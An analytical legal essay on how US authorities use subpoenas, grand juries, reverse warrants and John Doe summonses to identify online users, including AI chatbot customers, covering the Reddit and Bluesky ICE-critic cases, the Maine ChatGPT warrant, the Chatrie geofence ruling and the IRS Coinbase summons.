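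The user lives in the Pacific Northwest and posts mostly about local matters. After an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January, the user posted where the officer grew up and had once lived, details that were already widely reported. The user also wrote that they hoped he would move to a state penitentiary. Another post complained about airport security. The user's lawyers, from the Civil Liberties Defense Center (CLDC), told The Intercept that these were among the most aggressive posts they could find.

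On 12 March the lawyers asked the federal court in San Francisco, where Reddit has its headquarters, to quash the summons. Their client swore that they had no connection with importing anything. About two weeks later, the government withdrew the summons. CLDC counts the withdrawal as a victory, and it did keep the user anonymous for the time being. But the judge never ruled on the summons, so the case produced no decision that would stop DHS from trying the same thing on someone else.

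On 31 March a prosecutor in Washington issued a grand jury subpoena to Reddit about the same user, covering a period about three times as long as the earlier request. The Intercept reports that the subpoena came four days after the earlier request was withdrawn, while CLDC (2026) says it came the next day. Something similar happened to a user of X, who had posted a sarcastic remark about donating to the officer who shot Good, along with an address found elsewhere on social media. The user contested a DHS summons in a Texas court and had learned by early May that DHS had withdrawn it and that prosecutors in Washington had replaced it with a grand jury subpoena.

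When the government switched to a grand jury, the Reddit user lost their best argument, that they had imported nothing, because a grand jury can investigate any federal crime. The switch also moved the dispute across the country and put it under seal. Will Creeley of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reason (2026) that the government had not identified any post by the user that the First Amendment does not protect. Under *R. Enterprises*, prosecutors could issue the subpoena without identifying one.

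In June, Boasberg, the judge who had blocked the Federal Reserve subpoenas, refused to quash this one. He also refused to unseal the case, so it is hard to tell what First Amendment test he applied, if any. According to CLDC's *What Happens When the Government Doesn't Like Your Posts?* (2026), he paused disclosure while the user appealed. The appeal was still pending in late October, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), EFF and several trade groups filed a brief supporting the user. *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes the brief as a request to curb grand jury subpoenas that unmask critics. A ruling could settle how much First Amendment protection anonymous users have against grand juries in Washington.

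Other judges have been more suspicious of this kind of switch. In May 2026 the Justice Department withdrew an administrative subpoena to a children's hospital in California for the records of young transgender patients. The next day it served a nearly identical grand jury subpoena, issued from northern Texas. Judge Patrick Pitts blocked it in July, concluding that the department wanted to avoid another loss and force the dispute into a more favorable court. A judge in New York reached a similar conclusion about a subpoena to a hospital there. The government has appealed both decisions. Pitts relied on a constitutional right to medical privacy, which offers little protection to someone whose account contains political jokes. Still, the rulings show that people can sometimes stop a grand jury subpoena for data a company holds about them.

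### Investigation 18

On 16 November 2026 four anonymous users sued to stop what they say is a much larger operation. In *Bluesky Poster 1 v. Pirro*, they are suing the attorney general, the homeland security secretary and Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington. The plaintiffs filed public versions of their complaint and other documents on 27 November, after the court ordered the case unsealed.

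The plaintiffs allege that Pirro's office has issued at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to companies including Bluesky, X and Meta, under the name "Investigation 18". ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) says the true number is probably far higher. The ACLU, which represents the plaintiffs, also says that DHS sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas about ICE's critics in the past year, and moved to grand juries after users and companies resisted.

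The hundreds of subpoenas the ACLU cites are a small part of DHS's total. *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026) cites a court filing in which the department reported more than 185,000 administrative subpoenas since January 2025. That figure covers every purpose for which DHS uses them, so it doesn't measure how often the government targets critics.

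The plaintiffs argue that the investigation violates the First and Fourth Amendments because the government began it in bad faith, to gather intelligence on dissenters and retaliate against them. They want an injunction for themselves and for everyone else whose identity prosecutors have sought or will seek in the investigation. Their approach differs from the Reddit user's. It is hard to infer motive from one subpoena about one account, but 35 subpoenas could form the kind of pattern that persuaded judges in the Federal Reserve and Minnesota cases, if most of them concern ordinary political posts.

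The government denies any attempt to suppress speech. Robinson's *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (2026) reports that an ICE spokesperson told Newsweek the agency "investigates all credible threats towards its employees, officers and families". Some posts fit that explanation better than others. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that one plaintiff wrote "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting in New York. Most readers would take that figuratively, but an investigator might reasonably want to know more about its author. Another plaintiff is a college student whose posts included an expletive aimed at DHS, ICE and Trump, which is much harder to describe as a threat.

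Other evidence indicates that ICE has reacted badly to mere insults. *An ICE critic's email prompted a visit to the man's NY home* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that David Streever of Rochester emailed ICE's leader and compared him to a notorious Nazi. Agents came to his house, and he received a written warning to "discontinue" his criticism. In September a federal judge found that the government's threats had probably violated his right to free speech. That case involved no subpoena, but it makes a fear of retaliation more credible.

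Boasberg also has the new case. He had not ruled on the injunction by early December. The government's written response is due on 14 December, and he has set a hearing for 6 January 2027.

A warrant requirement would have made a difference. In March 2025, during an investigation of student protests at Columbia University, prosecutors applied for a warrant that would, among other things, have helped identify the people behind a pro-Palestinian Instagram account. A magistrate judge refused three times because the prosecutors had not shown probable cause, and found that the speech was lawful and not a true threat. A district judge agreed. The users did not have to hire lawyers or even know about the request.

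### Subpoenas for an AI customer's name

An AI provider's account records are as easy to subpoena as Reddit's. Suppose a programmer runs a website that uses an AI provider's API to translate neighbours' reports of ICE raids into Spanish. A prosecutor who knows which provider the site uses can subpoena the programmer's name, address and card number from that provider, and no judge sees the subpoena unless somebody objects.

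The programmer can object to a subpoena only after learning of it. The SCA does not require the government to notify a customer when it takes only records, so notice depends on the provider's policy and on whether a court has barred the provider from telling the customer. A user who is notified must then find a lawyer who can file in the right court before the provider's deadline, which was two weeks for Reddit under the grand jury subpoena of 31 March.

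The neighbours who send in reports are worse off, because the AI provider has no way to contact them. If a prosecutor subpoenas the programmer for the neighbours' names, the programmer may be the only person able to resist, and may not be able to afford a lawyer.

The provider can also object on its own behalf. Reddit said in its latest transparency report that it pushed back on four grand jury subpoenas about ICE-related posts in the first half of 2026, and that prosecutors either withdrew them or stopped pursuing the data. Whittaker links one of the four to the case that The Intercept reported, but a judge upheld the subpoena in that case in June and it is now on appeal, which doesn't fit well with Reddit's statement. Still, Reddit's report suggests that a platform can sometimes stop a grand jury subpoena without a ruling.

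Companies usually comply. According to The Intercept, Reddit received 423 subpoenas and 27 court orders from US agencies in the first half of 2025 and disclosed data in 82 percent of cases. In April 2025, DHS asked Google for help locating a Cornell student who had briefly attended a protest. EFF says Google complied without giving the student a chance to object. EFF has urged ten technology companies to insist on a court order before answering any DHS subpoena. A company can insist on one at little legal risk if the subpoena is administrative, but it cannot simply wait for a court order if the subpoena comes from a grand jury.

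An AI user who does get to court will have a harder time showing that the speech was harmless. The Reddit user's posts were public, so lawyers could review them and tell a judge that none was a crime. To make the same argument about private prompts, an AI user might have to show them to the judge, including prompts the government has not seen. The right to anonymous speech in *McIntyre* may not help, because many prompts never lead to anything the user publishes.

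Easily issued subpoenas are a sensible tool for investigating most AI misuse. A detective who has a fraudulent letter and a victim would naturally seek the account holder's name next. If she had to show probable cause to get it, many frauds would go unsolved, because she often can't establish probable cause without the name. But a prosecutor can use the same form to identify a critic, and the company's lawyer may be unable to tell the two requests apart. The subpoenas to Reddit and X did not specify the suspected crime.

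### Demands for an AI company's own records

Many subpoenas to AI companies seek records of the company's own conduct rather than a user's identity. In 2026, Florida, a multistate group of attorneys general, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought such records. Investigators might request safety policies, test results, or internal emails about a known danger. In these cases, the company itself is under suspicion and has its own reasons to object.

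The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand under 15 U.S.C. § 57b-1 when it has reason to believe that the recipient holds material relevant to a possible violation, such as a deceptive business practice. To challenge the demand, the recipient first asks the commission to withdraw or narrow it, and can then go to court. Just Security lists three organizations that won court orders against FTC demands by showing that the agency was probably retaliating against them for their speech.

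These investigations can collect users' data, as the hospital cases show. In 2025 the Justice Department sent more than 20 administrative subpoenas to medical providers, saying it was investigating them for health care fraud and false statements. Many of the subpoenas demanded the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of young patients. Nearly every court that ruled on the subpoenas sided with the hospitals or patients. A judge in Philadelphia struck out the three requests that would have identified patients, the only ones the hospital had contested. A Texas judge enforced a subpoena against a Rhode Island hospital, but ordered the hospital to send the records to him.

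A regulator investigating whether a chatbot harms teenagers could make a similar request. It might ask for every complaint from a user under 18, with contact details, or for the conversations in which a safety filter failed. The AI company might want to hand over conversations to show that its safeguards worked.

The Stored Communications Act should limit what these subpoenas can obtain if it covers the company. A regulator whose statute authorizes subpoenas could demand users' names, but it would need a warrant for their prompts. The FTC has no power to apply for a warrant, though a state attorney general who can bring criminal charges might. Removing the names would not clearly allow the company to disclose prompts without a warrant, since the Act restricts the disclosure of content whether or not it identifies anyone.

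Redaction may not protect users. When the Justice Department offered to accept anonymized records from a hospital system in Pittsburgh, Chief Judge Cathy Bissoon rejected the offer, finding that the records could not be truly anonymized. Chat logs would be hard to anonymize too, because users tell chatbots about their jobs, families and illnesses in their own words.

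## Search warrants that start from a prompt

A subpoena is of little use to the Ohio detective until she knows which account to name. If the AI company still has the chat in which someone requested the fraudulent letter, a judge could order the company to search its logs for the letter's text and identify the account. Lawyers call this a reverse warrant because police usually have a suspect before they search for evidence.

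Federal agents in Maine have already obtained such a warrant for a ChatGPT user.

### The Maine warrant to OpenAI

Brewster (2025) revealed the case in the Forbes article *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* in October 2025, a week after a court in Maine unsealed the warrant. The article calls it the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Pfefferkorn points out in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that similar warrants may still be under seal.

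Agents from Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of DHS, wanted to know who was running a group of child abuse forums on the dark web. According to heise's *Precedent*, they had been looking since 2019, and the suspect was involved in at least 15 forums with at least 300,000 users. The forums ran on Tor, a network that hides the internet addresses of websites and their visitors, so the agents could not trace the administrator through an internet provider.

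An undercover agent chatting with the administrator on one of the sites learned that he used ChatGPT. The administrator shared some of his prompts and ChatGPT's replies. One prompt was "What would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek?" Another was a request about a 200,000-word poem, though the exact wording of the request is not public. ChatGPT replied with a sample of comic verse about the Village People song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump, which the administrator pasted into the conversation.

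The two exchanges were useful, though neither had anything to do with child abuse, because they were so odd that probably only one ChatGPT account contained both. The agents quoted them in their affidavit and got a warrant for the data of whichever account matched.

Accounts differ on what else the agents requested. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* says the agents did not request identifying information, because they believed they already knew who the suspect was. Pfefferkorn and heise say the agents demanded names, addresses, payment data and the user's other conversations. All three rely on the Forbes article, but Pfefferkorn quotes its list of the data directly, so her account is probably more reliable. OpenAI complied by sending an Excel spreadsheet. The spreadsheet's contents are not public, and the warrant appears to be back under seal.

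The spreadsheet probably did little to identify the suspect. He had told the undercover agent in chats that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan, that he was having medical examinations, and that he was too overweight for the military to employ him. Military recruiters told the agents about an applicant who had been over the weight limit at his first interview in about June or July 2025. When the suspect later reported progress with his weight, the recruiters confirmed that the applicant was now within the guidelines. Prosecutors charged a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein, a US air base in Germany, with conspiracy to promote and distribute abuse material.

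The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can find an account from a few lines of text. Because the agents could identify their suspect without OpenAI's help, it is only weak evidence that finding an account this way will reveal who its user is.

The FBI's January 2026 warrant for prompts to Grok was more conventional, because the FBI already suspected a particular man of harassing a couple he knew. According to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, he allegedly used false reports to send armed police to their home and posed as the husband to make threats of a mass shooting. The warrant covered his conversations with Grok, and agents received the prompts used to make about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. They also allege that he used Grok to write a complaint about the husband to the husband's employer.

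Because the agents could specify whose account they wanted, nobody had to search other people's chats. The prompts were evidence of what the man had done, whereas investigators in the Maine case used prompts to identify the suspect.

### Geofence warrants and the *Chatrie* ruling

Police have used reverse warrants for phone locations for about a decade. They draw a virtual boundary, called a geofence, around a crime scene and use a warrant to require a company to disclose which phones were inside it at the time. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. Pfefferkorn notes that geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States.

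Google answered geofence warrants by searching a database called Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes if its owner had switched the feature on. As the warrants multiplied, Google worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement. It disclosed names only in the last step, so that police would narrow the list of phones before learning who owned them.

Police in Midlothian, Virginia, followed this procedure after a gunman robbed a credit union of $195,000 in May 2019. They knew from witnesses and cameras only that he had come from the direction of a church and seemed to be talking on a phone. A magistrate approved a warrant covering a circle with a 150-metre radius.

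| Step | What Google gave the police | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle during one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Locations inside and outside the circle during two hours, still without names | 9 |
| 3 | Identifying details, such as names and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three users was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right afterwards. When prosecutors charged him, he asked the court to exclude the location data. The trial judge ruled that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, 14 judges split evenly on whether obtaining the data was a search.

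On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that it was. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer, and that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much the police take. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to enable it and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some opt-in.

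The Court left the warrant's validity to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which was to decide whether each of the three steps met the requirements of probable cause and particularity.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. The warrant said that officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list but did not say how, and it did not require them to go back to the magistrate. Officers first requested the additional data and the account details for all 19 devices, and Jackson wrote that they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The data they received at the second step showed people travelling to and from homes, a school and a hospital.

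Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but on the ground that the location data was Chatrie's property. He also placed the start of the search earlier than the majority did, at step one, when the government compelled Google to "rummage through" Chatrie's data. That difference would matter if police ordered an AI company to look through everyone's chats.

In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito called the ruling an advisory opinion because it left in place the appeals court's finding that the police had acted in good faith, which was enough by itself to uphold the conviction. NC Criminal Law predicts that Chatrie will lose on that ground. On the merits, Alito would have applied the third-party doctrine because Chatrie had let Google use his location for its own business, including advertising. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him on that point, but unlike Alito, she accepts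 *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on cell-site records. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent that said the Court should not have taken the case.

The procedure is already obsolete. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

### Warrants for search terms

With a keyword warrant, police give a search engine a word or phrase and a range of dates, and the company identifies who searched for it. State supreme courts have disagreed about whether users have any constitutional protection against this.

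In August 2020 arsonists burned down a house in Denver and killed five members of a Senegalese family. The police guessed that whoever set the fire had looked up the address first, so they got a warrant for the accounts that had searched for it on Google in the 15 days before the fire. The results led them to a group of teenagers, including Gavin Seymour.

In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's constitution protects the privacy of a person's search history. It also held that copying the history interfered with Seymour's possession of it, a point Gorsuch cites in *Chatrie*. The court assumed that the warrant was defective because the police had no individual grounds to suspect each person whose searches Google examined. It still allowed prosecutors to use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

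Pennsylvania police used the same method after a man raped a woman in 2016. They asked Google who had searched for her name or address during the week before the attack. Someone had looked up her address a few hours beforehand, and the searcher's IP address led police to John Kurtz, who worked with her husband. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), the lead opinion concluded that Kurtz had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his search, largely because he had voluntarily shared it with Google. That reasoning became harder to defend six months later, when *Chatrie* rejected a similar argument about location data.

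In both cases, police solved a serious crime by correctly guessing what the offender had typed. Searching by address, however, risks identifying innocent people. Pfefferkorn observes that a search for everyone who looked up a street address could identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza delivery worker.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, has argued that reverse searches probably violate the Fourth Amendment and that the SCA probably doesn't authorize them either, according to Pfefferkorn's summary of his paper. The Act's text offers some support for the second argument. Section 2703(c) lets the government obtain information "pertaining to a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which suggests that Congress had a particular account in mind. But the singular generally includes the plural in federal statutes, and the section doesn't explicitly require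 the police to already know which subscriber they want.

Even if Ohm is right, a defendant may gain little from the argument. Section 2708 limits the remedies for nonconstitutional violations of the Act to those the Act lists, and excluding evidence from a trial is not one of them. The argument would be more useful to an AI company that wanted a legal reason to refuse a reverse warrant.

### Does *Chatrie* cover prompts?

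The holding in *Chatrie* mentions only cell-phone location. Alito wrote that a person's Google search history still falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine", and a government lawyer could make the same argument about a list of prompts.

The government's best argument would probably be that chatbot users truly share their prompts with the company. Kagan reasoned that people do not truly share their Location History with Google, because they don't want a third party to see or use it. A person who types a question into a chatbot does want the company's computers to use it to produce an answer. Every prompt is also a deliberate act, whereas location data accumulates while the phone is in someone's pocket. And if the company trains its models on users' chats, it resembles Google as Alito described it, a business partner with its own use for the data.

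The majority, however, treated Location History as a personal journal that users can consult and edit. A chat history is at least as much like a journal, and often more revealing. A phone's location might show that its owner went to a clinic, but a patient who asks a chatbot about the diagnosis writes down the reason for the visit. Arguing that a reverse warrant might expose only one prompt per person would not help the government either, since the Court refused to set a minimum amount of data.

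The arguments for protection are stronger. The government's point about sharing would also apply to someone who wants Google to deliver an email or send a reminder of a dentist's appointment, but the majority listed emails and calendar entries among the things people reasonably expect to keep private. Alito himself predicted that the ruling's limit to location would fade as quickly as the limits in *Carpenter* had.

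Lower courts could still resist. Pfefferkorn notes that many read *Carpenter* narrowly in cases about other kinds of digital surveillance. Before the Court decided *Chatrie*, she predicted years of litigation over how the decision would apply to AI.

Whether *Chatrie* covers prompts matters to a defendant, even though OpenAI already requires a warrant before it discloses content to US police. A person who has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a prompt cannot challenge the warrant for it as too broad, because in constitutional terms the police did not search anything of theirs. If *Chatrie* covers prompts, a suspect whom police found through a reverse warrant can at least ask a judge to examine the warrant.

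### How many people match a prompt?

The warrant would then have to satisfy probable cause and particularity. How hard that is depends partly on what counts as the place the police are searching.

In *Chatrie*, the government argued that it needed only probable cause to believe that Google had information that would help solve the robbery. By that reasoning, a warrant for a prompt is easy to justify. The Ohio detective has a letter that apparently came from a particular company's chatbot, and the company has the logs. Chatrie compared the first step to a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search the Fourth Amendment was meant to ban. If every account is a separate place, the police need grounds to suspect each account holder, and almost no reverse warrant would be lawful. The Maine warrant would probably fail too, if OpenAI had to search millions of innocent people's chats to find one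 account.

A workable middle position is to ask how many innocent people a search is likely to expose to the police. That number varies enormously with the text of the prompt. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time of the Maine warrant. Multiplying that figure by the share of users who typed a particular prompt in a given week gives an estimate of how many accounts would match. The shares below are assumed for illustration.

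| Text the company looks for | Assumed share of users | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| A common request, such as "make this letter sound more urgent" | 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 accounts |
| An odd question, such as the one about Sherlock Holmes and Q | 1 in 1 million | 800 accounts |
| The odd question plus a particular 100-word reply, word for word | 1 in 38 billion | The suspect's account and 0.02 others |

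The last row depends on chatbots usually choosing each word partly at random, so that two people who ask the same question seldom get the same long answer. Suppose that a second answer has a 90 percent chance of matching the first at each word, as long as it has matched up to that point. The chance that it matches for 100 words is then 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Among the 800 people who asked the question, the expected number of other matches is therefore about 0.02, so the chance that even one other account matches is roughly one in fifty.

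Given these figures, the replies were very valuable in Maine. The question about Sherlock Holmes alone might have matched hundreds of Star Trek fans, each with about a 0.1 percent chance of being the administrator. Courts have never put a number on the "fair probability" that a warrant requires, but 0.1 percent is surely too low to justify reading someone's chats. Adding the replies makes an innocent match unlikely. Pfefferkorn, without doing the arithmetic, also judges that the warrant's scope made false positives highly unlikely, and the EFF lawyer Jennifer Lynch told Brewster that the warrant appeared limited.

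The estimate could be wrong. Short or formulaic replies repeat much more often than this, and a search covering a year instead of a week would produce more matches. The fraudster in Ohio may also have edited the letter. The company would then have to search for similar texts, and the looser the search, the more people it would bring in.

A search for the letter's text in the Ohio case could also identify a victim, because one of the pensioners, or a worried daughter, may have pasted the letter into the same chatbot to ask if it was a scam. The warrant should therefore specify text that the model wrote, and exclude text that a user pasted in.

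Even an exact match shows only where the text came from. If the administrator in Maine had copied his Trump poem from a friend who had generated it, OpenAI would have identified the friend.

### Writing a narrower warrant

A warrant's particularity depends partly on its wording. A careful warrant for a prompt would quote the exact text, set start and end dates, and specify what happens if more accounts match than expected. The detective could first ask only for the number of matches. If the answer were 3,000, she would know that the text could not identify anyone, and the police would not have seen any user's data.

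Jackson's objection applies to the next steps. In Maine, the agents used the two exchanges to find an account and then demanded the user's other conversations under the same warrant. That may have been justifiable for a suspected administrator of child abuse forums, when only one account was likely to match. It would be much harder to justify if five accounts matched and four belonged to uninvolved people. If agents returned to the judge after the first step, the judge could decide whether a match, together with the other evidence, establishes probable cause to open the rest of the account.

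Police might try to avoid the warrant requirement by asking only for the account numbers of users who entered a particular prompt and calling the list a record rather than content. But the list reveals content, because anyone who receives it learns what each of those users typed. Under the Stored Communications Act, it would make more sense to require a warrant for the list, as for the prompts themselves. Once police have lawfully identified an account, they can subpoena the holder's name.

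Even a narrow warrant can be improper. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write a leaflet criticizing immigration raids and hands it out anonymously. The leaflet's text is probably unique, so a reverse search would find one account and expose no bystanders. But writing the leaflet is not a crime. The probable cause requirement should prevent such a warrant if the judge looks closely at what offence the police are investigating. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would contest a warrant for prompts about protesting, or about abortion in a state that bans it, and whether prosecutors will seek out judges willing to sign broad warrants.

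### What it means to be able to search every log

OpenAI's response in Maine implies that the company can search across accounts for a piece of text. Pfefferkorn reasons that if it can find one account that way, it can presumably list every account that entered the same prompt. She also lists unknowns, including how far back OpenAI can search, how burdensome the work is, and whether paid plans differ from free ones.

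This ability exposes every user to a search that they will probably never hear about. The majority in *Chatrie* said a search took place when the police "gained access" to the data, which suggests that people whose chats a company scans but does not disclose have not been searched. Gorsuch's approach would probably count the scan itself as a search, but no other justice joined his opinion, and the majority did not discuss the point. Users whose accounts don't match have no reason to go to court, so the company is the only party likely to object on their behalf.

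Companies have sometimes resisted such warrants. Google made the Virginia police shorten their list and has objected to at least some keyword warrants. OpenAI requires a request to unambiguously identify the account, which gives it a reason to resist any warrant that would match several users. But this is only company policy, and a judge who considers the warrant valid can order OpenAI to comply.

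More such warrants are likely. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) quotes Diggs, a former US attorney in Texas, as expecting "a lot more warrants" like the one in Maine. Google's experience suggests they could multiply quickly once police learn that a company can answer them. Brett Max Kaufman of the ACLU, quoted in CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers ‘major win’ for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026), warned after the decision that reverse searches of data held by companies other than Google would still threaten privacy.

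An AI company cannot avoid such warrants as easily as Google did by moving the data to users' phones. The model usually runs on the company's servers, so the company has to receive each prompt. It could delete chats soon after replying, or encrypt saved chats with a key that only the user holds. Either would also make misuse harder for the company to investigate, because it could no longer look back through an account's chats after discovering a fraud.

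In Maine, investigators would probably have caught the suspect even without those logs, because he had told an undercover agent a lot about his life. The Ohio detective has no suspect and no undercover agent, so if the email address and the bank account don't identify anyone, a searchable log might be her best way to find a name.

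## John Doe summonses for a whole class of customers

Investigators use a reverse warrant to find whoever typed a particular text. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, can use a John Doe summons to get the names of thousands of a company's customers at once, without probable cause. "John Doe" is a placeholder name for an unknown person. The summons covers only taxes, but it is the closest existing model for a law that would let an agency demand the names of everyone who may have misused an AI model.

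### The $100 bills in Middlesboro

In November 1970 a bank in Middlesboro, Kentucky, sent the Federal Reserve two deposits that each included $20,000 in $100 bills. The bills were paper thin and falling apart, as if someone had stored them badly for years. In the previous 11 months the bank had sent in only 218 $100 bills. The IRS suspected that someone had hidden the money to avoid tax, but the bank employees its agent interviewed could tell him nothing about the deposits. He issued a John Doe summons for the bank's records, and a vice president of the bank refused to comply.

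An appeals court sided with the banker because it read the tax code as requiring the IRS to know which taxpayer it was investigating. Seven U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed in *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that people who break the law may use aliases and hide evidence, so the IRS could not investigate properly if it had to identify them first. He accepted that the depositor might have an innocent explanation, such as a fear of banks. The trial judge had already narrowed the summons to slips for large cash deposits within a single month.

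Two of the seven, Justices Harry Blackmun and Lewis Powell, stressed how narrow the decision was. They noted that one person or firm had almost certainly made both deposits, and that the Court had not decided whether the IRS could use such a summons when it was investigating neither a particular taxpayer nor an identifiable group. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in dissent that review by a court "is no protection at all" unless judges have a measurable standard to apply. Congress set a new standard the following year, in 26 U.S.C. § 7609(f).

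### How the IRS gets a summons approved

The IRS's *Special Procedures for John Doe Summonses* (2025), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, allows only certain senior officials to issue a John Doe summons. An agent drafts the summons and sends the supporting facts to the agency's lawyers. The Justice Department must ask a federal district court for permission before the summons is served.

The hearing is *ex parte*, meaning only the government takes part. Bloomberg Tax's *Has the IRS Found the Next Swiss Bank John Doe Summons Program* notes that no other type of summons works this way. A company can't waive the hearing, even if it is willing to hand over the records. The IRS tells its staff never to serve a "friendly" John Doe summons without a judge's approval.

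The judge must find that the summons concerns a particular person or an identifiable group, that there is a reasonable basis for believing these people may have broken a tax law, and that the information is not readily available elsewhere.

A typical group in the manual is everyone who sold metal to a named dealer in 2018. The members should have a transaction or activity in common that bears on their taxes. Shared political beliefs or membership of a trade association would not normally be enough.

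The reasonable basis can come from the transaction itself, as it did with the decaying bills. Otherwise the IRS needs figures on non-compliance. In the metal example, agents had investigated 40 of the dealer's earlier suppliers and found that 30 had under-reported their income. In another example, 140 of 160 people who gave goods to a university had overvalued their gifts. A trade association in which 6 percent of known members had failed to file returns would not qualify, because that is about the national rate of non-filing. The IRS treats a non-compliance rate of 50 percent as a rough guide and warns staff that a lower rate makes the argument harder. This is internal advice, so a judge could accept a lower rate.

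To show that the information isn't readily available, the IRS must explain why its own files and public sources are incomplete or impractical to use. Showing only that they are inconvenient may not be enough.

In 2019 Congress added that the IRS may not issue a John Doe summons unless the information it seeks is "narrowly tailored" to the suspected failure to comply. The IRS treats this as a condition on the three findings, not a fourth requirement. That reading seems strained because Tax Notes' *IRS Allowed to Serve John Doe Summons on MoneyGram* quotes the sentence as beginning "shall not issue any summons".

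The company can still refuse to comply after the IRS serves the summons, and the IRS must then ask a court to enforce it. The judge applies the same *Powell* test as for other administrative subpoenas, which mainly requires a legitimate purpose and relevant records. Courts still use this test. A Florida judge applied it in 2026 to an ordinary summons that the IRS sent to a bank on behalf of the German tax authorities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Upholds IRS Third-Party Summons for German Tax Treaty Investigation* (2026).

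If a company resists the summons and the dispute lasts more than six months, the time limits for taxing or prosecuting its customers stop running until the dispute ends. The company must then notify the customers, which may be the first they hear of the summons.

Customers who find out about a John Doe summons have little chance of stopping it. Tax Controversy 360's *Sovereign Immunity Principles Bar Taxpayers from Challenging John Doe Summonses* (2017) describes a Michigan case about three bank accounts that the IRS knew only by number. The bank warned some of the holders, who sued under a federal financial privacy law. They lost because of the government's immunity from lawsuits.

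### The Coinbase summons

In 2016 the IRS issued a John Doe summons to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that claimed to have served 5.9 million customers. The IRS wanted records on every US customer who had made a transaction between 2013 and 2015, including complete profiles, identity checks, transaction logs and correspondence. Coinbase refused, and the IRS asked the federal court in San Francisco to enforce the summons.

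The judge was uneasy about the government's theory, observing in a July 2017 order that the same logic would let the IRS demand the records of every bank customer in the country, since everyone knows that some people under-report their taxes. *Coinbase Customer Opposes IRS Summons Enforcement*, a customer's brief published by Tax Notes, quotes the order.

During the case, the IRS narrowed its demand to accounts with at least $20,000 in one type of transaction (buying, selling, sending or receiving) in any one year. Taxgirl's *IRS Nabs Big Win Over Coinbase In Bid For Bitcoin Customer Data* (2017) reports that the IRS also dropped users it could already identify and those whose transactions Coinbase had reported to it on a tax form. That left 14,355 account holders, about one in 400 of the customers Coinbase claimed to have. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS summons of Coinbase records* reports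 that they had made 8.9 million transactions.

In November 2017 the court enforced the narrower summons in part. Coinbase had to hand over names, birth dates, addresses, taxpayer numbers, transaction records and account statements, but not correspondence or the records of its identity checks. The judge found that the summons had a legitimate purpose because Coinbase had millions of users, while only 800 to 900 taxpayers had reported bitcoin transactions in each of the years concerned (Money Laundering News, *IRS Will Obtain Identifying Information Regarding Clients Who Conducted Any Transaction*).

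Even if a different 900 people had reported in each of the three years, and all of them had been among the 14,355 in the narrowed group, at least 81 percent of the group would have reported nothing. Some of those people owed nothing, because buying bitcoin and keeping it doesn't create a taxable gain, but the proportion who hadn't reported was still high enough to justify the summons.

Courts have continued to approve such summonses. Tax Natives' *IRS issues John Doe Summonses* reports two in the weeks before mid-January 2025, one about gig workers and the other about offshore transactions. The offshore summons appears to be the one approved in the New York order that Legal Newsline's *Court authorizes IRS summonses targeting offshore tax evasion* describes. That order concerned a network of firms that may have helped Americans hide assets abroad.

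### Harper's challenge

James Harper had earned bitcoin as a consultant and kept some of it at Coinbase. In 2019 the IRS wrote to him that he might not have reported his transactions properly. Harper said he had reported all of them. He sued to make the IRS return or destroy his records, and lost in the First Circuit (*Harper v. Werfel*, 2024).

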